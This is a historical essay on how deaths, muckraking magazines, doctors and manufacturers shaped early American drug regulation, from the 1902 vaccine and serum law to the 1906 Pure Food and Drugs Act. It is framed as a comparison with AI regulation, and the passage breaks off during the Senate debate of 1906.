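# How disasters, journalism, doctors and industry brought the American medicine market under regulation, and whether AI faces the same conditions

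## The medicine market before federal regulation

Patent medicines were ready-made remedies, usually with secret formulas, that American makers sold to the public under brand names. Despite the name, very few makers ever took out a patent. "Proprietary medicine" is a more accurate term, and critics called these medicines nostrums. For most of the nineteenth century, almost anyone in the United States could bottle a mixture, advertise it as a cure for tuberculosis and sell it in a shop or by mail. Congress passed an act against adulterated drug imports in 1848, but no general federal law governed what domestic makers put in their medicines or claimed about them.

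Congress ended this freedom in stages. In 1902 it passed a law on vaccines and serums. In 1906 the Pure Food and Drugs Act outlawed interstate trade in "adulterated" (impure or substandard) and "misbranded" (falsely or misleadingly labeled) goods. From 1938 manufacturers had to show the government that a new drug was safe before selling it. Some of these laws came shortly after deaths, but other deaths led to no law. Historians disagree about how much disasters, journalists, doctors, manufacturers and officials each contributed to the change. The same uncertainty now matters for artificial intelligence (AI), as governments decide how much to require of developers by law.

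### What the trade sold

Samuel Hopkins Adams's series *The Great American Fraud* (1905), published in the magazine *Collier's Weekly*, helped bring about the 1906 law. It sorted the medicines people swallowed into harmless frauds and dangerous drugs. Adams wrote as a campaigner, but much of his evidence came from state laboratories, coroners and the makers themselves.

Many of the big brands were mainly alcohol and water. Hostetter's Bitters contained 44 per cent alcohol by an official state analysis, which is stronger than most whisky today. Ayer's Sarsaparilla contained 26 per cent, and Lydia Pinkham's remedy for women contained 20. Peruna, the most prominent brand of the day, was roughly one part alcohol to three parts water, plus seven drugs that made up less than half of one per cent. A former agent estimated that a bottle cost 15 to 18 cents to make, and it sold for a dollar. The company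 claimed that Peruna cured only "catarrh", but in its handbook it classed pneumonia, indigestion, kidney disease and appendicitis as catarrh of one organ or another. Some customers were teetotallers who did not know they were drinking alcohol, while others lived where liquor was illegal and knew what they were buying. In August 1905 the federal Office of Indian Affairs forbade licensed traders to sell Peruna to Native Americans, because people were buying it to get drunk.

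Other products contained stronger drugs. Mrs. Winslow's Soothing Syrup, for teething babies, contained about one grain of opium alkaloids per ounce, according to Werner Troesken's *The Elasticity of Demand With Respect to Product Failures* (2010). The American Medical Association attributed ten children's deaths in three years to a smaller rival, Kopp's Baby's Friend. Powders for nasal catarrh contained up to 4 per cent cocaine. Headache powders relied on acetanilide, a cheap painkiller that could stop the heart. A full dose of Bromo-Seltzer contained about ten grains of it, when the standard medical dose was four. Using newspaper reports, Adams listed 23 people who had died between October 1903 and August 1905 after taking acetanilide remedies without a prescription.

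Liquozone was at the other end of the range. It was nearly 99 per cent water with a little sulphuric and sulphurous acid, and its makers recommended it for cancer, malaria and dandruff. *Collier's* had a laboratory infect 24 guinea pigs with anthrax and treat half of them with Liquozone. All 24 died within a day.

Only a minority of medicines were dangerous. Troesken quotes a chemist's summary, published around 1880, of analyses of 938 secret remedies: 52 per cent contained only harmless or inert ingredients, 25 per cent contained medicinally powerful ones and 22 per cent contained something violent or poisonous. Deaths were therefore scattered, and most customers had no injury to complain about.

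Adams estimated that Americans would spend about 75 million dollars on patent medicines in 1905, a little under a dollar per person. That may be low. The journalist Mark Sullivan, in an article reprinted in Adams's book, put the figure at 100 million. He started from the 1900 census, which valued the industry's yearly output at 59.6 million dollars, and allowed for five years' growth to reach 75 million at wholesale prices, which he then raised to estimate what the public paid. Troesken reports that the industry ranked 38th of 259 by value of output in the 1909 census. Real spending per person on its products grew 114-fold between 1810 and 1939, while real income per person grew fivefold.

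Advertising drove these sales. Makers had been buying newspaper space since 1708, when a Boston paper advertised Daffy's Elixir Salutis, according to the Library Company of Philadelphia. Sullivan estimated that by 1905, $40 million of the $100 million went to newspapers. The advertisements relied on testimonials, and makers especially valued those from famous people. Peruna's company published a pamphlet of endorsements from members of Congress, but Adams found nothing in 21 of the 36 quoted letters to indicate that the writer had ever tasted the product.

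### Why buyers could not protect themselves

Buyers could not tell what was in the bottle, and a printed formula did not always help. Orangeine, a headache powder, published its ingredients, but the word "acetanilid" meant nothing to most readers. Buyers learned little more from taking the medicine, because most sick people recover whatever they take. A customer with a cold drank Peruna, got better and gave Peruna the credit. Testimonials came only from customers who had survived. Buyers could not count on newspapers to warn them either. The J. C. Ayer Company's standard advertising contract let the company cancel if the newspaper printed anything harmful to its interests, and two other large advertisers used identical wording.

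In a history of American food and drug regulation, the economist Marc Law draws on George Akerlof's 1970 argument that when sellers know more about quality than buyers do, bad products, which Akerlof called "lemons", can drive out good ones. Suppose an honest cough syrup costs 60 cents a bottle to make and is worth a dollar to a sick buyer, while a sham costs 15 cents and is worth nothing. The bottles look alike, and buyers know only that half of them are shams, so a sensible buyer will pay at most 50 cents. At that price, the honest maker loses 10 cents on every sale and goes out of business, while the sham's maker earns 35 cents and stays in business.

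The medicine trade grew for more than a century, although this reasoning alone implies that it should have collapsed, since sensible buyers would pay nothing once only shams were left. It grew partly because buyers never found out that the medicines were shams. Customers learn the quality of what economists call an experience good, such as a loaf of bread, by using it, and can then buy elsewhere. They cannot judge the quality of a credence good even after use. According to Law, the therapeutic merit of medicines is a credence quality, so a maker who cheated on it had little to fear from disappointed customers.

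Troesken offers a further explanation with a small model. A buyer puts the chance that a medicine works at 1/(k + f), where k stands for medical knowledge and is at least 1, and f is the number of failures the buyer has seen. If a cure is worth 500 dollars and k is 1, the buyer will pay up to 250 dollars after one failure, 167 after two and 125 after three. After 3,000 failures the buyer will still pay about 17 cents, roughly what a bottle of Peruna cost to make. The chance never reaches zero, so the buyer will always try a cheap enough product. Because the medicines fail, these customers stay in the market while newly sick people join them, and sales rise. Troesken assumes the formula instead of estimating it from data, and the basic model leaves out natural recovery, so it fits chronic disease far better than colds.

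In *A Normal Market*, Peter Leeson (2022) disputes that buyers were at a disadvantage. Leeson studied patent medicine in England between about 1750 and 1830, using more than 700 newspaper advertisements and the ingredients of over 180 products, and concluded that customers, doctors and makers shared the same mistaken medical ideas. Physicians prescribed much the same remedies, and the makers believed in their products. If so, the market's problem was shared ignorance, which no regulator of the time could have corrected.

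The argument is persuasive for its own period but much weaker for America in 1905. By then chemists could analyse a medicine's contents, and physicians knew what acetanilide did to the heart. Some sellers also knew the limits of their products. Peruna's owner told Adams that no drug, except possibly quinine for malaria, would cure any disease, and he attributed any benefit to the patient's faith. The people reading Peruna's advertisements did not have that information.

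### Why courts and state laws did not fill the gap

An injured customer could in principle sue. But the maker was often in another state, beyond the reach of the customer's local courts, and Marc Law and Gary Libecap (2006), in *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, judge such suits ineffective for goods that crossed state lines. It was just as hard to prove that a medicine had caused the injury. Mary Bispels, an 18-year-old in Philadelphia, took two Orangeine powders for a headache in July 1905 and died three hours later. The coroner found that she had died of kidney and heart disease, "aggravated by" acetanilide poisoning. After a verdict like that, a maker could always argue that the patient would have died anyway.

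State legislatures acted mainly on food. Nearly every state passed a pure food law between 1880 and 1900, and most of these laws aimed at honest labels. *The Origins of State Pure Food Regulation* (Law 2003) found that the evidence fits an attempt to give buyers better information more closely than an attempt to shield traditional producers from new competitors. Only about half the states assigned enforcement to a particular agency, and Law and Libecap called the statutes elsewhere window dressing. They found little sign that manufacturers had corrupted state officials. Enforcement was weak because state governments were small and short of money.

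The Constitution limited what even a well-staffed state agency could do. Because Congress has authority over trade between states, a state could not regulate goods from elsewhere while they remained in their "original and unbroken package". A manufacturer could avoid a strict state's rules by shipping sealed cartons from a lenient one. As more food and medicine came from distant factories, state laws covered less of what people bought.

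Medicine makers also organised against regulation. The leading makers belonged to a trade body, the Proprietary Association, whose treasurer recorded spending of 8,516 dollars in 1904, including 6,607 for the legislative committee. Frank Cheney, maker of Hall's Catarrh Cure and later the association's president, came up with a clause, printed in red on every advertising contract, that voided the contract if a hostile law passed. He told fellow members that when a bill threatened the business, he wrote to about forty newspapers asking them to look at their contracts, and within a week every one had run an article against the bill.

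Other firms copied the clause. In March 1905 the Massachusetts House spent an afternoon debating a bill to require a list of contents on every bottle, and members passed round a bottle of Peruna to taste. Of the state's daily papers, only the *Springfield Republican* reported the debate. The bill did not become law. Michigan had such a law but did not enforce it. North Dakota passed a law requiring labels, from January 1906, to disclose opium, cocaine and several other drugs, and any alcohol above 5 per cent. The Proprietary Association resolved that its members should stop selling there. Leaving so small a market would cost the makers little, and the threat warned larger states against passing similar laws.

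### Four kinds of binding rule

A binding rule is a legal duty that the state enforces with penalties or by keeping a product or its maker off the market. A company's own promise is not binding, because the company can drop it. American medicine law came to use four kinds of binding rule, which the table lists from mildest to strictest.

| Kind of rule | What the maker must do | When the authority steps in | Example |
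|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling law | State certain contents, truthfully | Once the product is on sale | North Dakota's drug label law, 1906 |
| Policing after the fact | Refrain from selling impure or falsely described goods | Once the product is on sale, by seizure or prosecution | Pure Food and Drugs Act, 1906 |
| Licensing of makers | Obtain permission to be in the business | Before the maker may sell | Federal law on vaccines and serums, 1902 |
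| Premarket review | Submit evidence about each new product | Before that product may go on sale | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 1938 |

Real statutes mix these approaches, as the 1906 act did by combining label requirements with seizure and prosecution. The order still matters because it reflects who has to find out whether a product is bad. A labelling law leaves the decision with the buyer, which would have helped the teetotaller with a bottle of Peruna but did nothing for the addict. A New York druggist told Adams that customers read the labels on catarrh powders to pick the one with the most cocaine. Policing after the fact puts the burden on officials, who must discover a harmful product and prove their case while people go on buying it, so people are harmed before anyone is prosecuted. Licensing lets an authority check a maker's competence in advance, though a competent maker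 can still bring out a bad product. Under premarket review, the maker must produce the evidence before anyone can buy the product. But later research that Law reviews suggests that federal drug approval has reduced the supply of new medicines.

### The forces behind the laws

Five forces recur in the history of these rules. A catastrophe can be a focusing event, a sudden and visible harm that pushes an issue onto the political agenda. The press relied on income from medicine advertising for decades before a few magazines took up muckraking, the investigative journalism of the early 1900s. Doctors, through the American Medical Association, wanted quack remedies off the market, partly to protect patients and partly, as Law and Libecap point out, because the remedies competed with their own services. Industry was divided. The Proprietary Association fought federal control of its products, while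 many food manufacturers wanted one national law in place of dozens of state ones, and some hoped for regulatory capture, a rule shaped to favor them over their rivals. The regulating agency was the Bureau of Chemistry in the Department of Agriculture, whose regulatory arm became the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1930. The bureau's chief, Harvey Wiley, lobbied for a law that would expand its powers.

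## 1879 to 1904: a quick law for vaccines and a quarter-century of failed food and drug bills

Members of Congress began introducing bills for a general food and drug law in 1879, but Congress had passed none of them by the end of 1904. In the spring of 1902, however, a bill to regulate vaccines and serums went from introduction to the president's signature in under three months. The same small group of senators decided the outcome of the vaccine bill and the general bills.

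### Thirteen deaths in St. Louis

Diphtheria antitoxin worked, unlike most of what the patent medicine trade sold. Diphtheria bacteria give off a toxin that damages the heart and nerves and causes a tough membrane to grow in the throat, which can suffocate a child. Technicians made the antitoxin by injecting a horse with increasing doses of toxin until its blood was rich in antitoxin. They then bled the horse, let the blood clot and bottled the serum. The treatment cut the diphtheria death rate in Paris hospitals from 52 to 25 per cent, according to *The Public Health Service and the Control of Biologics* (Parascandola, 1995). New York City's health department began distributing antitoxin in January 1895, and the drug companies Parke-Davis of Detroit and H. K. Mulford of Philadelphia started selling it at about the same time.

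Doctors saw early that bad serum would be a problem. In November 1894 the Prussian board of health decided to test all serum for purity and strength before use. *The Diphtheria Cure* (1895) recounts that Joseph Kinyoun, who ran the American government's small Hygienic Laboratory, reported the decision and predicted that many worthless products would reach the American market. Congress did not follow Prussia's example. In February 1901 *Tetanus in Diphtheria Antitoxin* (1901) described some twenty deaths in Italy among patients given serum from a Milan institute, but those deaths did not lead to an American law either.

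St. Louis made its own diphtheria antitoxin on a small budget. Amand Ravold, a part-time city bacteriologist, and Henry Taylor, a janitor, bled horses that the city stabled on the grounds of the poorhouse. One of them was Jim, a retired milk-wagon horse who had yielded more than 30 quarts of antitoxin. They bled Jim on 30 September 1901, and two days later he fell ill with tetanus and was put down. The September serum should have been thrown away, but the August batch had run out, and Taylor sent out some of the September serum instead. On 26 October a doctor told the health department about two children who had developed tetanus after taking antitoxin. By 7 November thirteen children had died, three of them sisters. Ross DeHovitz reconstructed these events in a 2014 article in the journal *Pediatrics*, which US Deadly Events' *Tetanus tainted (horse blood) diphtheria antitoxin, St Louis,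 MO* quotes at length.

After a long session with the chief of detectives, Taylor told the city's inquiry that he had thought the serum was safe. According to Coleman (2016), in *Early Developments in the Regulation of Biologics*, the label gave the date of an earlier bleeding, and nobody had first tested the serum on guinea pigs. In February 1902 the inquiry found Ravold negligent and called for both men to be dismissed. Wellcome Collection notes that they had broken no law, because none covered making such products.

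Newspapers across the country followed the deaths for weeks, and the fear spread well beyond St. Louis. In Chicago, parents refused to let doctors use antitoxin, and diphtheria deaths there rose by a third in November 1901. According to a newspaper report from that month, the death rate among diphtheria patients in St. Louis had been about 35 per cent until the city began giving antitoxin away six years earlier, and had then fallen almost at once to a little over 6 per cent.

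### The disputed vaccine deaths in Camden

That same autumn, a smallpox epidemic that had begun in the South three years earlier was spreading across the country. Many people had no choice about vaccination. In an interview for KWBU's *How The 'Pox' Epidemic Changed Vaccination Rules* (2011), the historian Michael Willrich described New York policemen holding down men in their nightclothes to be vaccinated. Willrich said the state compelled people to take the vaccine but made no effort to ensure that it was safe.

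In Camden, New Jersey, about eighty recently vaccinated people developed tetanus, and eleven of them died, by Coleman's count. The FDA's historian, Suzanne Junod (2002), in *Biologics Centennial*, counts nine deaths in New Jersey and attributes them to contaminated vaccine. At the time, however, Camden's board of health found no contaminated vaccine and concluded that the tetanus had entered later, when the scabs fell or rubbed off. Critics replied that tetanus had never followed vaccination on this scale before and that nearly all the vaccine had come from one maker, Mulford. The dispute was still unresolved when Congress acted.

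Federal tests then cast doubt on the whole industry. In February 1902 Milton Rosenau, who had succeeded Kinyoun at the Hygienic Laboratory, told the New York Academy of Medicine that vaccines from various makers contained large numbers of bacteria. This showed that manufacturing was dirty, though not that Mulford's vaccine had carried tetanus to Camden. Mulford's competitors were anxious to distance themselves from the company. The Detroit firm Parke, Davis & Co. declared in a letter to a medical journal, *Parke, Davis & Company's Vaccine Virus* (1902), that none of the deaths in Camden and five other towns had followed the use of its product.

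### What the 1902 act required

On 1 July 1902 President Theodore Roosevelt signed *To regulate the sale of viruses, serums, toxins, and analogous products* (1902), now known as the Biologics Control Act. Biologics are medicines that come from living things. Only establishments licensed by the Secretary of the Treasury, whose department then included the Public Health Service, could make vaccines, serums or antitoxins for sale across state lines or in the District of Columbia. Each package had to show the product's proper name, the maker's name, address and licence number, and the date after which the product might no longer work. Treasury officials could inspect plants during reasonable hours. The law also banned false labelling, and anyone who broke it risked a fine of up to 500 dollars, a year in prison, or both.

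The act licensed establishments, and a licensed maker did not have to submit evidence that a given product was safe or that it worked. *History of Federal Regulation*, a survey hostile to the FDA, overstates the act by saying it required federal approval of every biological drug before sale. Coleman explains that the Public Health Service believed it could not refuse a licence for a useless product, so it read the act narrowly in order that fewer worthless drugs would carry a government licence number. Officials later added requirements that the act did not mention, including a standard for the strength of diphtheria antitoxin in 1905 and, from 1906, bacterial testing of every lot of smallpox vaccine. Vaccine became much cleaner. Before the act, a vaccinated arm was often sore enough to keep people from work for days or weeks, and afterwards this was unusual.

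### Who wanted the act

In the usual account, the deaths created public pressure, the Medical Society of the District of Columbia proposed a law and Congress passed it. Parascandola and Junod both tell it roughly this way, though Parascandola writes that the Hygienic Laboratory helped the society and Junod writes that Congress did not consult the Public Health Service. Coleman rejects this account and argues that the large manufacturers wanted the law and the Public Health Service quietly helped them get it.

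The makers' main motive was fear of government production. City health departments had been among the first to make antitoxin, and the companies had been trying for years to push them out. Mulford brought several lawsuits, and more than four thousand doctors and druggists signed a trade journal's petition asking New York City to stop. The federal Department of Agriculture was also giving farmers free vaccine against blackleg, a cattle disease. Parke-Davis complained to Senator James McMillan of Michigan, who told the department in 1899 that it should not hand out serum any more than it should hand out pitchforks.

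The deaths could have settled the argument over public production either way. St. Louis's antitoxin was a government product, and opponents of public production used that to support their case. *New York Medical Jurisprudence Society* (1902) reports that at a New York meeting in December 1901, a doctor named W. R. Inge Dalton contrasted poorly equipped city laboratories with commercial firms that had millions invested and every reason to be careful. But the Camden vaccine came from a private company, and in Massachusetts opinion was moving toward public production. Boston's board of health asked the legislature to let the state make smallpox vaccine, and in June 1902 the state board recommended that the state make the vaccine and give it away. A Public Health Service official said in 1917 that if federal regulation had not worked, governments would have ended up making the products themselves.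 Federal inspection let the companies tell customers that their products were safe, which weakened the case for public production.

The bill's path through Congress also suggests powerful backing. Four Republican senators, Nelson Aldrich, William Allison, Orville Platt and John Spooner, controlled the Senate and generally opposed the regulation of business, yet Spooner introduced the bill on 4 April. It went to McMillan's committee on the District of Columbia instead of the Commerce Committee, where it belonged. It passed both houses in June without a committee hearing, a floor debate or a recorded vote. The Medical Society's statement in support mentioned only the city-made serum in St. Louis and left out the vaccine deaths in Camden. Coleman takes this as a sign that the society's friends in the Public Health Service did not want to embarrass the companies.

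Coleman calls this circumstantial evidence overwhelming, but the archives no longer hold the Public Health Service's papers on the bill, and no document records an agreement between it and the companies. The bill might also have passed quickly because it was short and affected only a handful of manufacturers, so nobody had much reason to object. There is firmer evidence that the big companies wanted strict rules. In August 1902 Parke-Davis wrote to the Public Health Service that "the regulations cannot be too stringent for us" and suggested several, including the employment of expert scientists and rigid tests before release.

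Strict rules were also good for business. The Surgeon General reported that inspectors visited ten plants, recommended licences for six and refused four, two of which later corrected their faults and passed reinspection. Several other makers closed rather than face inspection, and eight ended up with licences. New York City's health department stopped selling antitoxin to other cities in 1903. Emrich (2015), in *Diphtheria Antitoxin, Biologicals, and the Growth of Mulford and Lederle Laboratories*, attributes this partly to the improved quality of commercial antitoxin and partly to pressure from drug manufacturers. It is hard to tell how much Parke-Davis wanted to restore public confidence and how much it wanted to be rid of smaller competitors, since the rules did both.

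The press covered the deaths heavily but paid little attention to the law. *The New York Times* called for closer supervision of commercial makers in November 1901 and endorsed the bill the following April, despite describing it as "a dangerous expansion of Federal authority". According to Junod, the signing drew no comment or publicity. If the companies were behind the bill, the lack of publicity suited them, because the law was meant to reassure the public and would have been less reassuring if people had seen it as an industry project.

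### Trades that blocked one another

The case for a general law was that buyers could not detect many food frauds themselves, as one congressman told the House in the mid-1880s. Few in Congress disputed that adulteration was common, but members could not agree on how to define it, because every definition would help one trade and hurt its rival.

Most of these rivalries began when someone found a cheaper way to make a familiar product. Lard makers mixed cottonseed oil into lard and sold it as pure, which angered the farmers who raised hogs and grew the corn to feed them. In 1890 Senator Paddock of Nebraska introduced a bill against food fraud, which he also expected to improve the reputation of American exports. Supporters claimed the backing of state legislatures, wholesale grocers and druggists, boards of trade and farm organisations. Congress did not act on the bill in 1890 or 1891. In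 1892 a weakened version passed the Senate with strong support from corn and hog producers, but the cottonseed oil producers used their representatives to stop it in the House, as Law and Libecap recount.

The baking powder makers caused the next deadlock. Older powders used cream of tartar as the acid that makes dough rise, and newer ones used alum, which was cheaper. Each side called the other's product dangerous, and scientists who testified before Congress disagreed about how either affected digestion. Cream of tartar makers wanted wording that would put alum at a disadvantage, while alum makers wanted guarantees that officials would not enforce the law against them. The historian Oscar Anderson judged that by 1900 a bill would meet opposition from one camp or the other however its sponsors phrased it.

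Whiskey makers also fought over the bills. Distillers of straight whiskey in Kentucky, Maryland, Virginia and Pennsylvania were losing customers to cheaper blends from Illinois, Indiana and Ohio. They wanted the bills to make sellers label any mixture or blend and show what was in it. The blenders' trade body, the National Wholesale Liquor Dealers' Association, said this would give away trade secrets and organised against every bill that contained such a clause. Food companies that used preservatives or glucose also feared that officials would single them out.

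Congress could regulate a single trade when the politics were simpler. In 1886 dairy farmers got a tax of two cents a pound on margarine, and yearly fees of $600 for manufacturers and $48 for retailers. Local butchers and cattlemen who wanted to hold back the big Chicago packers supported the Meat Inspection Act of 1891. The packers supported it too, because foreign buyers wanted inspected meat. A general food and drug bill could not be settled this way because it combined the disputes over cottonseed, alum and whiskey, and the losers in each could join forces to defeat it.

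### Patent medicines and the newspapers

The argument over medicines was mainly about how to define a drug. The *United States Pharmacopoeia*, which doctors and pharmacists had compiled since 1820, listed standard drugs and the tests for their purity. The *National Formulary*, which pharmacists first published in 1888, covered others. A bill that applied only to the drugs in these books would have exempted Peruna and most other patent medicines, which a broader definition would have included.

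The American Medical Association wanted the broader definition, and so did the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, the country's leading women's campaign against drinking, which objected to the alcohol in the remedies. The Proprietary Association feared that officials would go on to judge whether its members' remedies worked. Its legislative committee warned that a broad definition "would practically destroy the sale of proprietary remedies in the United States". Newspapers that depended on the makers' advertising also lobbied against such a bill. The broader definition therefore turned a rich industry and much of the press against the bill, but the narrower one would have given doctors and temperance campaigners little reason to support it.

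### The campaign for a general law

Some manufacturers wanted a federal law because state food laws conflicted, so a label legal in one state could be illegal in the next. The director of a large Chicago wholesaler told a Senate committee around 1899 that the city's merchants and manufacturers had been "clamoring for a national pure-food law" for ten years, and that it took a lawyer for each state to know the rules. These firms also hoped for preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws, because it might free them from the strictest states' rules. But they mainly wanted uniform rules, and each trade still fought over what those rules should be.

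Harvey Wiley became the Department of Agriculture's chief chemist in 1883. He led the Bureau of Chemistry, which had begun in 1862 with a single chemist, according to Neal Museum's *Drug Regulation in the United States Part I* (2024). From 1887 the bureau published studies of adulterated food, and by the mid-1890s Wiley was publicly calling for a national law. A 1902 Senate report compiled two decades of such work by various investigators, who had found watered milk, butter mixed with margarine, lard stretched with cottonseed oil, and canned goods containing glucose or preservatives not listed on the label.

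Nearly all of this was cheating rather than poisoning. Scientists disagreed about whether preservatives such as borax were harmful, and nobody could show that manufactured food had caused many deaths. In 1902, when Congress authorised the department to set food standards, Wiley sought better evidence by recruiting young government employees to eat concentrated doses of preservatives, including boric acid and formaldehyde. Newspapers named the men the "poison squad", and they inspired popular songs. They eventually had digestive trouble, which made good publicity but did not show whether the small amounts in ordinary food were harmful.

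Some people were wary of Wiley, whose bureau was likely to enforce the new law. He detested blended whiskey and worked with the straight distillers against the blenders, so the blenders had good reason not to want him enforcing a law on labels. Some state food officials opposed a federal law because it might make them redundant. Others suspected that Wiley was too close to certain manufacturers.

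Wiley's most reliable allies were women's organisations. The General Federation of Women's Clubs, the Woman's Christian Temperance Union and the leaders of the home economics movement all lobbied for a ban on adulterated and mislabelled goods. Ellen Richards, a home economics leader, had argued in an 1885 book on food adulteration that modern households bought everything and knew far less about common goods than their grandmothers had. Wiley often spoke at women's clubs about the dangers of adulterated food and drugs. The clubs gave the campaign members in every part of the country, but most of them could not vote. Each household also had little at stake, perhaps a few cents on a tin of lard, while a labelling clause could cost a whiskey blender most of the business.

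All of these disputes came together in a general bill that covered patent medicines and required labels to disclose blends and preservatives. From June 1902 Aldrich, a former grocer, held up the bill with Spooner's help, and in March 1903 the Senate voted not to consider it.

### Why one bill passed and the other did not

In the same month, June 1902, Aldrich and Spooner let the vaccine bill through. The main difference between the two decisions was what the affected companies stood to gain or lose if Congress did nothing. A general distrust of federal power cannot explain both decisions, and neither can a shortage of time, since the vaccine bill passed in the last days of the session.

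Parke-Davis and Mulford stood to lose business without regulation, because parents were refusing antitoxin and a health department that stopped trusting private vaccine could make its own. Patent medicine makers faced no similar threat. Deaths from headache powders were scattered and hard to trace to a particular maker, and nobody proposed that the government produce medicines like Peruna itself. The Proprietary Association therefore succeeded whenever a session of Congress ended without a law.

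The vaccine makers also agreed about what made a product bad. No company used tetanus as a cheaper ingredient, so a rule against contamination did not favor one recipe over another, as a rule against alum would have, and eight companies could accept the same inspector. The firms that the law hurt were small ones that could not pass inspection, and they had no trade group like the National Wholesale Liquor Dealers' Association to defend them.

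The deaths still mattered. The companies had fought public production for years with lawsuits and petitions, but in Coleman's account the disasters of 1901 made them want federal licensing urgently. The Milan deaths only months earlier had moved no one in Washington. Passing the law took both the deaths of enough American children at once for every newspaper to notice and a trade whose leading companies could use a law. The food reformers had no comparable disaster, and their bill threatened several large industries. Even a disaster might have helped them less, because the owners of canned meat and soothing syrup companies preferred to have no law at all.

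## 1905 and 1906: magazine exposés and the first general drug law

*Collier's Weekly* printed the first of Samuel Hopkins Adams's articles on patent medicines on 7 October 1905. On 30 June 1906 Theodore Roosevelt signed the Food and Drugs Act, a general law of the kind Congress had failed to pass for a quarter of a century. No mass poisoning preceded it, and the trades that had blocked earlier bills still objected. But in the winter of 1905–06 the reformers gained a national audience, because a few magazines printed exposés that most newspapers would not.

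### The magazines take up patent medicines

Law and Libecap attribute the rise of the new magazines to faster presses, cheaper photographic illustration and lower postal rates. Publishers could sell a national magazine for less than ten cents and make their money from advertising, and they found that exposés of business and politics sold copies.

*The Ladies' Home Journal* attacked the medicine trade first. Its editor, Edward Bok, was writing against the trade by 1904, and the journalist Mark Sullivan investigated it for the magazine. Sullivan found that companies that promised women confidential medical advice sold the women's letters to brokers, who resold them for half a cent each. One broker had 44,000 letters from women who had written about enlarging their busts. Another kind of broker supplied endorsements, and quoted $75 for a senator's and $40 for a congressman's.

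Sullivan's longest article was about the trade's hold over newspapers. According to the University of Pittsburgh's online history of the campaign, the *Journal*'s publisher thought it too long and legalistic and offered it to Norman Hapgood, the editor of *Collier's*. Hapgood ran it on 4 November 1905, during the series he had hired Adams to write.

Adams covered the trade one type of product at a time: Peruna on 28 October, Liquozone on 18 November, and headache powders and soothing syrups on 2 December. Each article named brands, gave their contents and, where possible, named the dead. Reier's *The Struggle for Federal Food and Drugs Legislation* counts twelve articles by Adams, seven of them published before the law passed. The series did not begin as a campaign for the federal bill. In the opening article, Adams wrote that most of the legislation would have to come from the states, and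 predicted that the business would collapse within five years if newspapers and magazines refused its advertisements.

### How an advertising contract silenced a newspaper

The big makers' contracts let them cancel if a hostile law passed or if the newspaper printed anything harmful to them. The J. C. Ayer Company's contract applied the second condition to anything "in the reading columns or elsewhere", so it covered paid advertisements as well as news. When a wealthy St. Louis businessman tried to buy newspaper space across the country to reprint one of Bok's articles, only a few small Texas papers ran it.

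Under either condition, a newspaper could still print what it liked, but it would lose the contract. One lost contract might not matter much, but the makers acted together. After the *Cleveland Press* ran a series of articles against the "drug trust", a man named Cooper wrote to fifteen manufacturers asking them to use their influence. Six cancelled by telegram within 48 hours, costing the paper more than 18,000 dollars. Its owner then promised that none of his papers would print such articles again. Cooper proudly told this story at a meeting of the Proprietary Association, and Sullivan quoted it from the minutes.

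The condition about new laws led newspapers to lobby against them. The association kept an agent in every state to read each day's new bills. When one threatened the trade, the agent telegraphed its text to headquarters, which printed copies for the members. Each member then reminded the newspapers he had contracts with in that state about the terms. On 14 February 1905 Frank Cheney, who invented the clause, wrote to newspapers across Massachusetts, listing five bills that would force him to stop advertising there and referring the publishers to their contracts. In response, one publisher ran an editorial against the label bill and its author, had a marked copy sent to every legislator, and threatened to withdraw the paper's support from his own district's representative. The legislators did not know about the contracts, so they took this for public opinion at home.

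Cheney defended the clause in a letter to William Allen White, editor of the *Emporia Gazette* in Kansas. Cheney advertised in more than 500 Kansas papers on three-year contracts, at about 8,000 dollars a year. If the state banned his product, he would owe up to 24,000 dollars for advertising something he could not sell. This was a sensible reason for a cancellation clause, and North Dakota's label law had just shown that the risk was real. But in his speech to the association, Cheney had recommended the clause as a way to "shift the responsibility" for fighting bills onto the newspapers. *Collier's* printed the letter and the speech side by side. The letter did not defend the silence condition in the contracts of Ayer and others.

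Sullivan wrote as a campaigner, and a few papers, such as the *Springfield Republican*, had defied the medicine makers. But his evidence was unusually good because it consisted of the association's own minutes and the makers' printed contracts.

The contracts also help explain why deaths from patent medicines had never caused an outcry. The 23 people on Adams's list of acetanilide deaths had died over nearly two years, in towns from New York State to Iowa, and never more than two together. Local papers reported the deaths but almost always left out the product's name. A reader in Ohio who learned of a sudden death after a headache powder could not tell which powder it was, or know that a woman in Philadelphia had died the same way. Adams's list brought these cases to a national readership for the first time.

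### Chemists, doctors and clubwomen

Law and Libecap report that Harvey Wiley's Bureau of Chemistry supplied analyses of patent medicines to groups that wanted proof of their dangers, and that Wiley worked closely with Adams while Adams was gathering material. Reier reports that both men were also in close touch with congressional leaders in the last stages of the bill. Wiley was therefore a source for the journalism, an adviser on the legislation and its main beneficiary within the government. State laboratories had also analysed many of the same products, so the chemical evidence did not depend on him alone.

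Doctors had been slower to act. Their journals carried advertisements for "ethical" medicines, which makers promoted only to doctors and which were often no better than those advertised to the public. Adams described a physician's article announcing a new drug. One leading medical journal refused it because the drug was proprietary, but more than twenty other medical publications then printed it as ordinary reading matter. In 1905 the American Medical Association set up a Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry to examine proprietary drugs and list the acceptable ones.

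The association also reprinted Adams's articles in its journal and sent them to physicians around the country, who then lobbied Congress. It later published the series as a book, and nearly 500,000 copies were distributed, according to the University of Pittsburgh. It is unclear how many of these were in circulation before Congress voted. EBSCO's reference article *Pure Food and Drug Act and Meat Inspection Act* places the book's success before Roosevelt's message to Congress in December 1905, but the series was still running then. One surviving association edition dates from 1907. The reprints sent to doctors are therefore better evidence of the association's influence on the law than the book's sales.

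Women's organisations had more experience with the subject. The General Federation of Women's Clubs formed a Pure Food Committee in 1904, which wrote about two thousand letters and sent circulars to every state. After the Collier's articles, Congress received many petitions about patent medicines. In June 1906 the Congressional Record (1906) listed one from 42,000 clubwomen in support of the pure food bill.

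### The Senate gives way

In his message to Congress on 5 December 1905, Roosevelt asked for a law against adulterated and misbranded food, drink and drugs. Senator Weldon Heyburn of Idaho introduced a bill the next day and brought it up for debate on 10 January. Unlike earlier versions, it made company officers personally responsible for offences and dealt with liquor separately from food.

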